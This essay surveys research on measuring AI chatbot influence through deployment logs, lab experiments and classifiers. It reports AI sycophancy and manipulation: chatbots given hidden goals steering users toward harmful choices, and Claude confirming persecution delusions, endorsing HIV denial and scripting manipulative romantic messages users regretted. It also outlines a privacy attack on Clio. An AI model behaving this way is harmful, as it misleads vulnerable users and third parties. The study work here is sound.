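# Deployment logs and platform data as evidence on real-world AI influence

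## What counts as platform data, and how does it differ from a laboratory study?

Platform data consists of the records that AI chatbot companies keep of how people use their products. It includes stored conversations, measurements of how long and how often people chat, and results from experiments in which different users get different versions of the product. Laboratory experiments have only partly answered whether AI systems manipulate the people who talk to them, how often, and which people. Platform data can help answer these questions.

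Laboratory studies in this field are usually run online. Volunteers accept a small payment, discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot for some minutes, and give their opinion before and after. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and participants could earn an extra 25 cents for staying engaged and on topic. In three of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and the topic was a British policy question chosen by the researchers.

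Platform data comes from conversations that people start for their own reasons. For example, someone who has fallen out with a brother over their late mother's house might open a chatbot most evenings for four months to talk about the dispute. No researcher set the topic or offered a bonus, as one might in a laboratory study, and what this person decides will affect their family.

### A laboratory experiment on hidden objectives

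Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. They gave each of 233 participants either financial or emotional decisions to make. The emotional scenarios concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work. Every scenario came with a pre-written request for help and four possible responses, one sensible (taking active steps to deal with the problem) and three harmful (withdrawing, venting, blaming oneself). Participants rated the four options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

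All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions. The neutral one was instructed to help. The manipulative one had a hidden objective to steer the participant toward a particular harmful option. Its instructions assigned 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for any other harmful choice and none for the sensible one. A third version had the same objective plus a list of established psychological tactics.

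In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and in 12.8% with the neutral one. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the rate (41.5%). Participants also noticed little difference, with 86.4% finding the manipulative chatbot helpful and 87.1% finding the neutral one helpful.

This is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden objective can move people, but not of how often chatbots in ordinary use do so, because the researchers wrote the objective themselves. The problems belonged to an imaginary person, and the researchers had screened out volunteers with mental or physical health conditions. Later experiments have used a similar design. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 488 people who spent half an hour on a study and sent a manipulative chatbot seven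 to ten messages. Those who received no warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's hidden goal, but the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that movement the manipulation caused.

### What the companies' records contain

A deployment log is the stored record of conversations between real users and an AI system in ordinary use. It holds what both sides wrote and very little else. In the case of the quarrelling siblings, the log would contain the draft of an angry letter but would not show whether it was sent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, notes that someone who follows the chatbot's advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Logs can also lack basic information about the user. For example, OpenAI's platform did not collect the gender or earlier AI familiarity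 of the users studied in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can also get logs without the company's involvement if users give them their own conversation history, a practice known as data donation.

Usage telemetry is automatically recorded measurements of behaviour, such as session length, return visits and ratings, without the text of the conversations. Phang and colleagues used message counts to find what they called power users, people who ranked among the 1,000 most active by voice messages on a given day. Telemetry would record that our user came back on ninety evenings, but not whether the person was getting excellent help or had lost the ability to decide anything alone.

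In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. This is a randomised trial on live users, and it is the only part of platform data that can show cause and effect by design. It can only detect changes in what the company measures, so a test that tracks only return visits would miss a change in what users believe about their family members. There are also ethical limits on such tests. Phang and colleagues held that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so they recruited separate participants for that part of their research.

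### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons. Researchers disagree slightly about how it relates to persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion, which they define as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Sabour and colleagues treat the two as opposites. The difference matters little, because both teams make the same key distinction between open appeals to reasons and covert use of people's weaknesses.

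The chatbot is using ordinary persuasion if it advises our user to wait a month before writing to the brother and explains why. It is manipulating the user if it invents a legal deadline to push them toward a paid service. If it agrees that the brother is a thief based on one angry paragraph, it is showing sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts warrant. Sycophancy can leave a person with a false belief that nobody intended them to have. Dependence is a condition of the user, not a form of influence, and it can develop even when all the advice is honest. For example, a person who cannot answer a text message without first consulting the chatbot is dependent on it, even if its answers are good.

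A log contains the words of a conversation, but manipulation also depends on the objective behind a reply and the reply's effect on the reader's thinking. Researchers who study logs therefore look for signs of manipulation, usually with a classifier, an automated grader (here mostly a language model with written instructions) that labels conversations or messages. Laboratory studies can test how well such signs track actual influence because they measure beliefs before and after the conversation, and the results are discouraging.

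Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They gave two versions of the model a hidden goal and told one of them to pursue it with manipulative tactics. On questions of public policy, manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of that version's responses and 8.8% of the other's, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much the two versions influenced people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind.

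In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) applied four existing detection methods to 1,035 conversations in which they had recorded the participants' beliefs. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, at 0.137, where 1 would be a perfect match. Labellers also find it hard to agree on the signs themselves. When two members of Smith's team labelled the same 100 chatbot replies, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement), and a language model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11).

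These signs still have value. Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person whether or not it succeeds, and logs can record such attempts. But the number of manipulative-looking messages doesn't measure how many people were manipulated.

Sharma and colleagues define their terms with this caution in mind. Their main measure, disempowerment potential, is whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They use the term actualised disempowerment only when the conversation itself contains signs that the distortion happened, such as regret or action on a false belief. Both categories are broader than manipulation. For example, a conversation can count as having disempowerment potential when a user has the chatbot write every message to their brother and sends them all unchanged, even though nobody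 has deceived anyone.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what the same person would have believed or done without the AI, or with a different AI. Nobody can observe it directly, but a randomised trial can estimate it using a comparison group. In the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 42.3% of cases ended in a harmful switch when the chatbot had a hidden objective, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. We can therefore attribute only the difference, about 30 percentage points, to the hidden objective. A deployment log has no such comparison group. If our user breaks off contact with the brother in the third month, we can't tell from the transcript whether that would have happened anyway.

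Comparing different groups of users within the log does not solve the problem, because the groups may differ in some confounder, a factor that affects both AI use and the outcome. A confounder can make the two correlate even if AI use has no effect on the outcome. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers for emotional content over nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, and most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as written ones. But in a 28-day trial that randomly assigned voice to some of its 981 participants, the same team found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. Their explanation is that people who already want emotional contact choose voice, which would make that wish the confounder.

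### Rare events, chosen topics and real stakes

What a log can supply, and a laboratory cannot, is a base rate: how common something is in the whole population of conversations or users. In the experiments above, manipulation was as common as the researchers chose to make it. In ordinary use it may be very rare, and then the size of the sample decides whether anyone sees it. Take 0.076%, the share of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues' classifier marked as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The expected number of cases is the rate multiplied by the number of conversations:

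1,000 × 0.00076 = 0.76

1,500,000 × 0.00076 = 1,140

At a rate of 0.076%, a study of 1,000 single conversations would contain less than one case on average, and it would have about a 47% chance of containing none (0.99924^1,000). The 1.5 million conversations in Sharma and colleagues' log would contain about 1,140, enough to study which topics they cluster in. These would be conversations that a classifier flagged, not confirmed cases of harm. One user in a long crisis could account for dozens of them, so the number of users could be smaller.

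Ordinary use also differs from the laboratory in what people talk about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a field experiment, gives some idea of how much this can matter. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation like those in laboratory studies.

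The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved them by only 0.034, or about one point, in large part because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, and 40% never did, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to prompt it. A laboratory study measures the effect of a conversation that most people would not have on their own.

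This finding may not generalize far. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm views on basic income. The person with the inheritance quarrel brings it up every evening unprompted, so the bottleneck that Velez and colleagues found would not protect that person. For personal troubles, short experiments on assigned topics could understate the influence of chatbots just as well as overstate it.

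Laboratory studies also handle length of use badly. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most rarely or never set off the classifiers for emotional content, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers and one session each would probably miss that small group. Even with three months of records, the researchers could not say why some users' conversations became more emotional over time. The chatbot might have caused the change, or something might have happened in the users' lives.

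Laboratory studies also involve lower stakes than real use. Akbulut and colleagues note that research ethics rules out inflicting real harm on participants, and Shen and colleagues kept self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion out of their scenarios for the same reason. These limits are right, but they leave the people most likely to come to harm largely absent from the experimental evidence. Those people do appear in deployment logs. Sharma and colleagues found users in acute crisis among Claude's conversations, some of them asking what to do about their own marriages, money and health.

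## How are millions of private conversations measured, and what does protecting privacy cost?

Sharma and colleagues used language models to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations and found users in crisis in some of them. No person read the conversations. The researchers worked from counts of how many fell into each category and short descriptions of what similar conversations had in common. The study's figures are therefore only as accurate as the models' grading. Keeping the transcripts from human readers protected users' privacy, but it also made grading mistakes harder to find.

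The researchers used Clio, a tool that Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the literature still uses the old name.

### From transcript to statistic

The sample held 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, screened all of them. It discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such users. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

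A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three measure disempowerment potential, which is how much the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. The other four measure circumstances that might make the distortion worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability such as a mental health crisis. If a conversation scored moderate or severe for potential, the model also checked it for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

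The grading instructions for reality distortion tell the model to consider how often the chatbot endorses doubtful claims, how confidently it does so, how much is at stake and whether the user pushes back. Confident statements about another person's thoughts count as claims of fact. If the chatbot assured the person in the inheritance dispute that the brother had definitely been planning this for years, that would count toward reality distortion, and more heavily if the user were about to sue. Role-play that the user knows to be role-play doesn't count.

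Next, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a structured summary of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converted the summaries into embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering method. A language model then described each group, using illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words, so a quoted phrase in a description may be one that no user typed. Clio also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, as Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains.

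The study calculated the rates of severe cases from grades of individual conversations. Its estimates of what the chatbot did in those cases, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, are less direct. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 label the group descriptions, then weighted each label by the size of its group. For reality distortion, 132 descriptions represented 7,200 conversations, so anything a description left out was missing from the estimate for every conversation in that group.

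### OpenAI's fixed questions

OpenAI used a simpler method. Phang and colleagues built EmoClassifiersV1 to study emotional use of ChatGPT. It is a set of 25 questions that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad questions are about whether the conversation as a whole suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence on the chatbot.

The remaining twenty are narrower. Twelve are about the user's messages, for example whether the user is seeking emotional support. Six are about the chatbot's messages, for example whether it uses a pet name or makes demands on the user. Two are about exchanges between user and chatbot, such as whether the conversation involves a title like girlfriend or husband.

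The broad questions serve as a filter. The software asks a narrow question only if at least one of the broad questions linked to it was answered yes, and otherwise records a no. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content, but the narrow questions can't catch anything the broad ones miss. The broad questions are mainly about signs of trouble in the user, so the software could miss a chatbot that pressures a cheerful person to keep talking. It is therefore better suited to finding distressed users than manipulative chatbots. OpenAI later built a second version with 53 classifiers and no filter, but ran it only on conversations from its randomised trial.

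Another problem is that long conversations are more likely to be counted as positive by mistake. In the trial, the software applied the narrow questions to each message separately and counted a conversation as positive if any one message was. If the model wrongly classified 1% of messages as positive, a conversation of five messages would have a 5% chance of a false positive, and one of 100 messages would have a 63% chance. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so researchers could mistake this error for an effect of heavy use.

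Phang and colleagues worked out an adjustment. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged, it gives the chance that a random draw of K messages includes at least one flagged message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set to 10, one flagged message out of 40 gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1. In the trial data, the adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's but left the overall pattern similar. For the ordinary ChatGPT logs, the team applied each question to the whole conversation at once, so errors did not accumulate across messages.

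Fixed questions give counts that researchers can compare across groups and over time, but they cannot reveal behaviours that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers can sometimes find these behaviours in Clio's groupings. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated the AI as a master. From the descriptions of the groupings, without reading any transcripts, they learned that the grader had also mistakenly flagged users who made the AI call *them* master. These reversed cases were the second most common type in the category.

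### How well do the graders agree with people?

Phang and colleagues checked EmoClassifiersV1 against a small set of internal examples and published no accuracy figures for it. As indirect support, they report that among roughly 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. The classifiers evidently pick up something real, but we can't tell from this correlation how many individual labels are wrong.

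Sharma and colleagues had one person grade 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, then compared those 350 grades with the model's. Users had rated all of the conversations with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers deliberately included extra cases that looked severe. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as the person in 260 cases (74.3%) and came within one level in 337 (96.3%).

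The study's main text gives only the more flattering figure, that over 95% of grades fell within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the true grades were spread evenly, random guessing would come within one level 62.5% of the time, and a grader that always answered "mild" would do so 75% of the time. The test also counts confusing moderate with severe as a success, although the study's best-known figures are rates of severe cases. Moderate is supposed to mean that the chatbot validated a questionable belief, and severe that it confirmed a delusion or made something up. Because there was only one human labeller, there is no way to know how often two people would agree on where that line falls.

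The researchers tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations, again from feedback data. It discarded 12% of those with any moderate or severe rating, hence the claim that it keeps almost 90%. But the researchers compared its results with those of Claude Opus 4.5, not a person, so the figure excludes any case that both models missed. The test data also differed from ordinary traffic. The screening model let through about 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of the December sample, and its miss rate may have differed too.

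The written descriptions are less reliable than the grades. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some descriptions were not fully faithful to the transcripts. In its original tests, Clio recovered the topics of synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, but those tests covered only topics. Anthropic now warns against citing such figures to support groupings that judge the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotions, because nobody validated those groupings.

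According to the same guidance, Clio is biased toward negative findings because its standard instructions tell the model that descriptions of harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps to surface real problems, but it can also lead the model to describe plain agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If a question requires the model to find a fault in every conversation, it will report one every time. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the groups only to understand what each category contains.

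By that standard, the design behind Sharma and colleagues' headline rates is fairly sound, because it used fixed categories and always allowed "none" as an answer. The breakdown into kinds of behaviour deserves less trust because it depends on the groupings.

### Rare events and small error rates

A classifier that is right nearly all the time can still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Sharma and colleagues report neither for severe cases, so the values below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

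Take one million conversations, of which 760 are true cases. Assume a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

True flags: 760 × 0.9 = 684

False flags: 999,240 × 0.001 ≈ 999

Of the 1,683 flags, only 41% are right. The raw rate is 0.168%, which is 2.2 times the true rate of 0.076%.

If the error rates are known, a standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can undo the distortion. Write p for the true rate, q for the rate of flags, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flags consist of the true cases that the classifier catches plus the other cases that it gets wrong:

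q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p = (0.001683 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00076, which is the rate we started from.

The published 0.076% for severe reality distortion is itself a rate of flags, so it belongs in the formula as q. With a specificity of 99.9% the result is negative, which is impossible. A classifier that bad would have flagged at least 0.1% of conversations even with no true cases at all. So the low published rate is itself evidence that specificity was at least about 99.92%. Within the small range that remains, the true rate still varies a great deal:

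| Assumed specificity (sensitivity 90%) | Corrected rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.029% | 34% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 87% |
| 100% | 0.084% | 100% |

Such a high specificity is more plausible than it looks, because the screener had already removed 93% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 110,233 conversations and rated about 1,140 of them, roughly 1%, as severe for reality distortion. The accuracy of these flags depends on how often the model wrongly grades a personal or emotional conversation as severe. If it does so once in a hundred times, nearly all the flags could be false, but at once in a thousand, about nine in ten are right.

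Fifty conversations are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. When a test of n ordinary conversations finds no false flags, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 6% for 50 conversations. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a false flag. The feedback data, part of which a human labeller has already read, could probably supply that many.

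The evidence for actualised disempowerment is even weaker. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many in a large dataset, but a low false-alarm rate could still explain the results. Actualised action distortion appeared in 0.018% of the sample, or about 270 conversations, out of 13,172 that had scored moderate or severe for action distortion. A false alarm in one of every fifty of those would be enough to produce roughly all 270.

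Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actualised harm a likely lower bound, because regret often goes unrecorded. This is plausible, but it accounts only for missed cases and not for false alarms. The error bars don't cover false alarms either, because they reflect chance variation in which conversations entered the sample. With 1.5 million conversations, that variation is tiny, and the range for severe reality distortion is about 0.072% to 0.080%. Uncertainty about the grading is many times larger.

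### Conversations are not people

Even an accurate rate per conversation would not give the share of users affected. Suppose that 200,000 people have a total of one million conversations in a week, and that 760 of the conversations, or 0.076%, are severe. If each severe conversation involves a different person, 0.38% of users are affected. If 38 people have twenty severe conversations each, the share is 0.019%, one-twentieth as large.

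The period also matters. If severe conversations occurred at random, a person who has 200 conversations a year would have a 14% chance of at least one. They almost certainly don't occur at random, and may well cluster in a small group of users, as emotional cues did on ChatGPT. Converting the rate into a number of people requires knowing how concentrated the severe cases are, which the Claude study could not measure.

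OpenAI could track individual users over time because it attached the classifier labels to internal user identifiers. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier and followed that share from day to day. They could also match the labels to the same person's survey answers.

### What the privacy rules remove

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had no such links because, they state, privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. If the person in the inheritance dispute opened a new chat every evening, the log would show ninety unconnected conversations, each perhaps mild. Reliance on the AI is a habit that forms over many conversations, but the model had to grade it from one at a time. It could catch people who said they couldn't cope without Claude, but would probably miss those who kept coming back without saying so.

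The researchers also could not grade a sample from the previous year, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. To look for trends, they used more than 500,000 conversations from the feedback data, which the company keeps longer. But people choose when to leave feedback, and their reasons can change. For example, if models improve and users complain less about simple failures, emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common than before.

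Researchers are also barred from reading the conversations, so they can't check a flag they doubt. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch without reading the text. In a 2026 pilot, the company had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data, because people use the two services differently.

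The minimum group size protects people whose situation is so unusual that a description might identify them. But it also means a pattern of harm affecting only a few dozen people may never appear in the descriptions, or may appear only after the software has merged it with something else. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially, which is sensible for privacy but would make rare harms harder to study.

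Chat logs don't record what happens after a conversation, and privacy rules determine whether researchers can find out. For example, to learn whether a user's angry letter reached their brother, a researcher would have to contact the user, which requires a link between the conversation and a person.

OpenAI's arrangement exposes its users to a different risk, because a table that marks particular accounts as lonely or emotionally dependent is sensitive even without the conversation text. The team stored the labels but not the text, and reports that it used the identifiers only to link labels and surveys. Anthropic's output gives far more detail about what happened in the conversations and much less about any one person. For studying manipulation, I expect OpenAI's linked data to be more useful than Anthropic's descriptions, since influence usually builds up over time.

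### How well does the protection work?

Clio protects privacy with layered rules of thumb: instructions to leave out personal details, minimum group sizes, and a final check in which a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these safeguards in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real conversations from WildChat, then simulated an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and some symptoms, can plant conversations, and tries to learn the person's illness from the published descriptions.

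When Claude models ran the tool and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack produced a confident answer for 26% of its targets in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a set of 10,000 and 2% in a set of 100,000. The confident answers were always correct. Across four families of models, 163 descriptions revealed an illness. The privacy check flagged none of these descriptions and gave more than half of them the top score.

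Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know when the company was sampling or what the researchers were asking, and the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from enormous traffic. The company also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the descriptions released in its pilot, and they identified no one. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover people close to a study, who might know its design and timing.

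The fall from 26% to 2% supports Anthropic's position, since real studies draw on far more traffic than the test did. The privacy check's failure is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how the leak happened. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every description by hand, which suggests the company doesn't rely on the automated check alone.

The main alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output will be almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a tool of this kind at Google. (Kairouz is an author of both papers.) The guarantee compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any possible result E of the tool M:

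Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding one conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. At ε = 1, it can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, with the same allowance.

Urania protects privacy by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions. Software groups the conversations, adding random noise in the process. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. The final description draws only on the most frequent keywords. This prevents users' text from reaching the description directly, but it also leaves out any detail that the list does not cover.

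Reports differ on how much protecting privacy reduces the quality of the summaries. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), which used Urania to study image requests, notes that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones without the privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues point to substantial losses on other measures, such as how many topics the summaries cover. They also note that Urania protects individual conversations rather than people, so someone with hundreds of them gets weaker protection.

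A company can publish a count with ε = 1 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is tiny next to 760 flagged conversations. Protecting a person who contributed up to 50 conversations would take noise with a standard deviation of about 71, or 9% of the count, which is still less than the uncertainty from grading errors. Rates like those in the Claude study could therefore carry a formal privacy guarantee with little loss of accuracy, but the rich descriptions are hard to protect.

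Combinations of attributes are also hard to measure. According to *SHIP* (2026), a paper on newer tools of this type, existing methods mostly release each attribute separately. Research on influence needs them together, because separate counts could show how many conversations involve a vulnerable user and how many involve a flattering chatbot, but not how many involve both.

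## What have AI companies found in their own conversation logs?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from their own conversation logs. Both counted things related to manipulation, such as false beliefs, flattery and signs of distress, rather than manipulation itself. Some of these are much closer to manipulation than others. The most serious cases make up well under 1% of conversations or weekly users at both companies. On Claude, they occur mainly when people discuss their personal lives.

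### Three kinds of distortion

The most detailed figures come from Sharma and colleagues, who presented their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They looked for three kinds of distortion in 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

All three could happen to the person in the inheritance dispute. The chatbot could distort their picture of reality by assuring them that the brother forged a signature. It could distort their value judgments if they ask whether wanting the house makes them a bad person and adopt its answer as their own. It has distorted their actions if they send a letter it wrote that doesn't express what they want.

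The moderate rates in this table come from the summary that Anthropic published with the study.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Conversations rated moderate or severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 | 0.018% |

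Action distortion is the most common of the three at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level. The grading instructions probably explain part of this. A severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, and few people do that in a single conversation.

The moderate and severe cases add up to 28,255, but one conversation can count under more than one heading. The share of all conversations with at least one such rating must therefore lie between 0.9% and 1.9%. It varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%, but the order of the topics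 is the same.)

About 720 conversations showed signs that a user's beliefs about reality had actually been distorted, and about 270 showed signs that a user's actions had been. The reality figure is more reliable, because a false-alarm rate of one in fifty could explain nearly all the action cases but only about 144 of the reality cases. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgments, but they don't conclude that it never happens, since people can drift away from their own values for years without noticing.

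The study also found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and severe emotional attachment to Claude in one in 1,200. Distortion potential was more common when users were vulnerable, attached to Claude or reliant on it. Signs of actual distortion rose most steeply with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. This fits the idea that people in trouble are easier to mislead. But the same model graded both the user's condition and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so one alarming feature could have raised several scores.

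### Persecution stories and scripted messages

The machine-written descriptions of similar conversations show what the flagged cases were like, but they tend to be negative and may not quote users exactly.

In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were working together to stalk them. They cited social media activity, technical glitches and coincidences of timing as evidence, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, the suspicions grew into elaborate conspiracy theories in which every new event counted as proof. Users asked "am I crazy?", but Claude seldom questioned the story or suggested talking to a professional. In other groups of severe cases, Claude assured people that they were prophets or divine beings, or endorsed dangerous medical ideas such as HIV denial.

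In the more familiar, moderate cases, users asked what a glance, an emoji or a slow reply meant, and Claude told them very confidently that the other person loved them. Overall, reality distortion was most often about other people's thoughts and feelings. Claude rarely invented facts. Far more often, it agreed with what the user already suspected or gave precise answers, such as percentages, to questions nobody could answer.

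In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe that there was a conspiracy, that someone had hidden romantic feelings or that a dead acquaintance was secretly alive. They acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages and ending relationships. Most expressed no regret and went on believing.

The regretted messages came from a different pattern, in which Claude wrote people's private messages for them. In the most extreme group, it supplied romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). Users sent them, reported the reply and asked for the next message, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

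In about 50 of the cases with signs of actual harm, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them. Their regret is good evidence that the messages did not express what they wanted to say, but it doesn't show that they would have written better ones alone.

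The scripts also affect people who do not appear in the log. The description of the romantic messages mentions "psychological manipulation tactics". The recipient was the target of those tactics, but the study treats the sender as the one at risk. Another group, rated moderate for action distortion, asked for finished news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, that would evade AI detectors. Any risk of manipulation there was to the readers, since it is hard to see what the users themselves lost.

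### Is it manipulation if the user asks for it?

Anthropic firmly concludes from these patterns that users "are not being passively manipulated". Users ask "am I wrong?" or "write this for me" and usually accept the answer. The company attributes the problem to people voluntarily giving up their own judgment and Claude going along with it.

The evidence for this is stronger for reality distortion than for value judgments and actions. For value judgments and actions, the grading instructions focus on users who hand over their decisions, so a conversation is unlikely to qualify unless the user asked for a verdict or a script. The finding that nearly all these users asked is therefore close to a restatement of the definition. The instructions for reality distortion are mainly about the chatbot's claims, but Sharma and colleagues still found that users most often sought the doubtful claims themselves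 and built on them, and that the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

But people can be deceived even when they ask for an answer. Someone who asks whether their brother is plotting against them presumably wants the truth, and a chatbot that replies "100% certain" is claiming something it can't know. A fraudulent fortune teller also deceives clients who ask for a reading, but does it for money, whereas nothing in the Claude descriptions suggests a hidden goal. If manipulation requires such a goal, most of these conversations are sycophancy, but some would count as manipulation if bypassing the person's reasoning is enough.

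In some of the conversations described, Claude also did more than go along with the user. In a group of conversations about marital conflict, some users corrected Claude's picture of their spouse or voiced mixed feelings. Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse, which put pressure on them to dismiss their own doubts, though nobody had asked it to. In another group, people believed they were awakening an AI's consciousness, and Claude told them they were "the most beautiful thing that could happen to fragments like us". Such messages could strongly influence a lonely person.

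None of the study's seven scales measures conduct of this kind, such as using guilt, stirring up fear or pressing people to keep talking. The study therefore supports the claim that the problems it looked for usually began with a user's request, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim. I think sycophancy is the right word for most of those problems. We don't know how often Claude manipulates people on its own initiative, because nobody graded the conversations for that.

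### Users liked most of the flagged conversations

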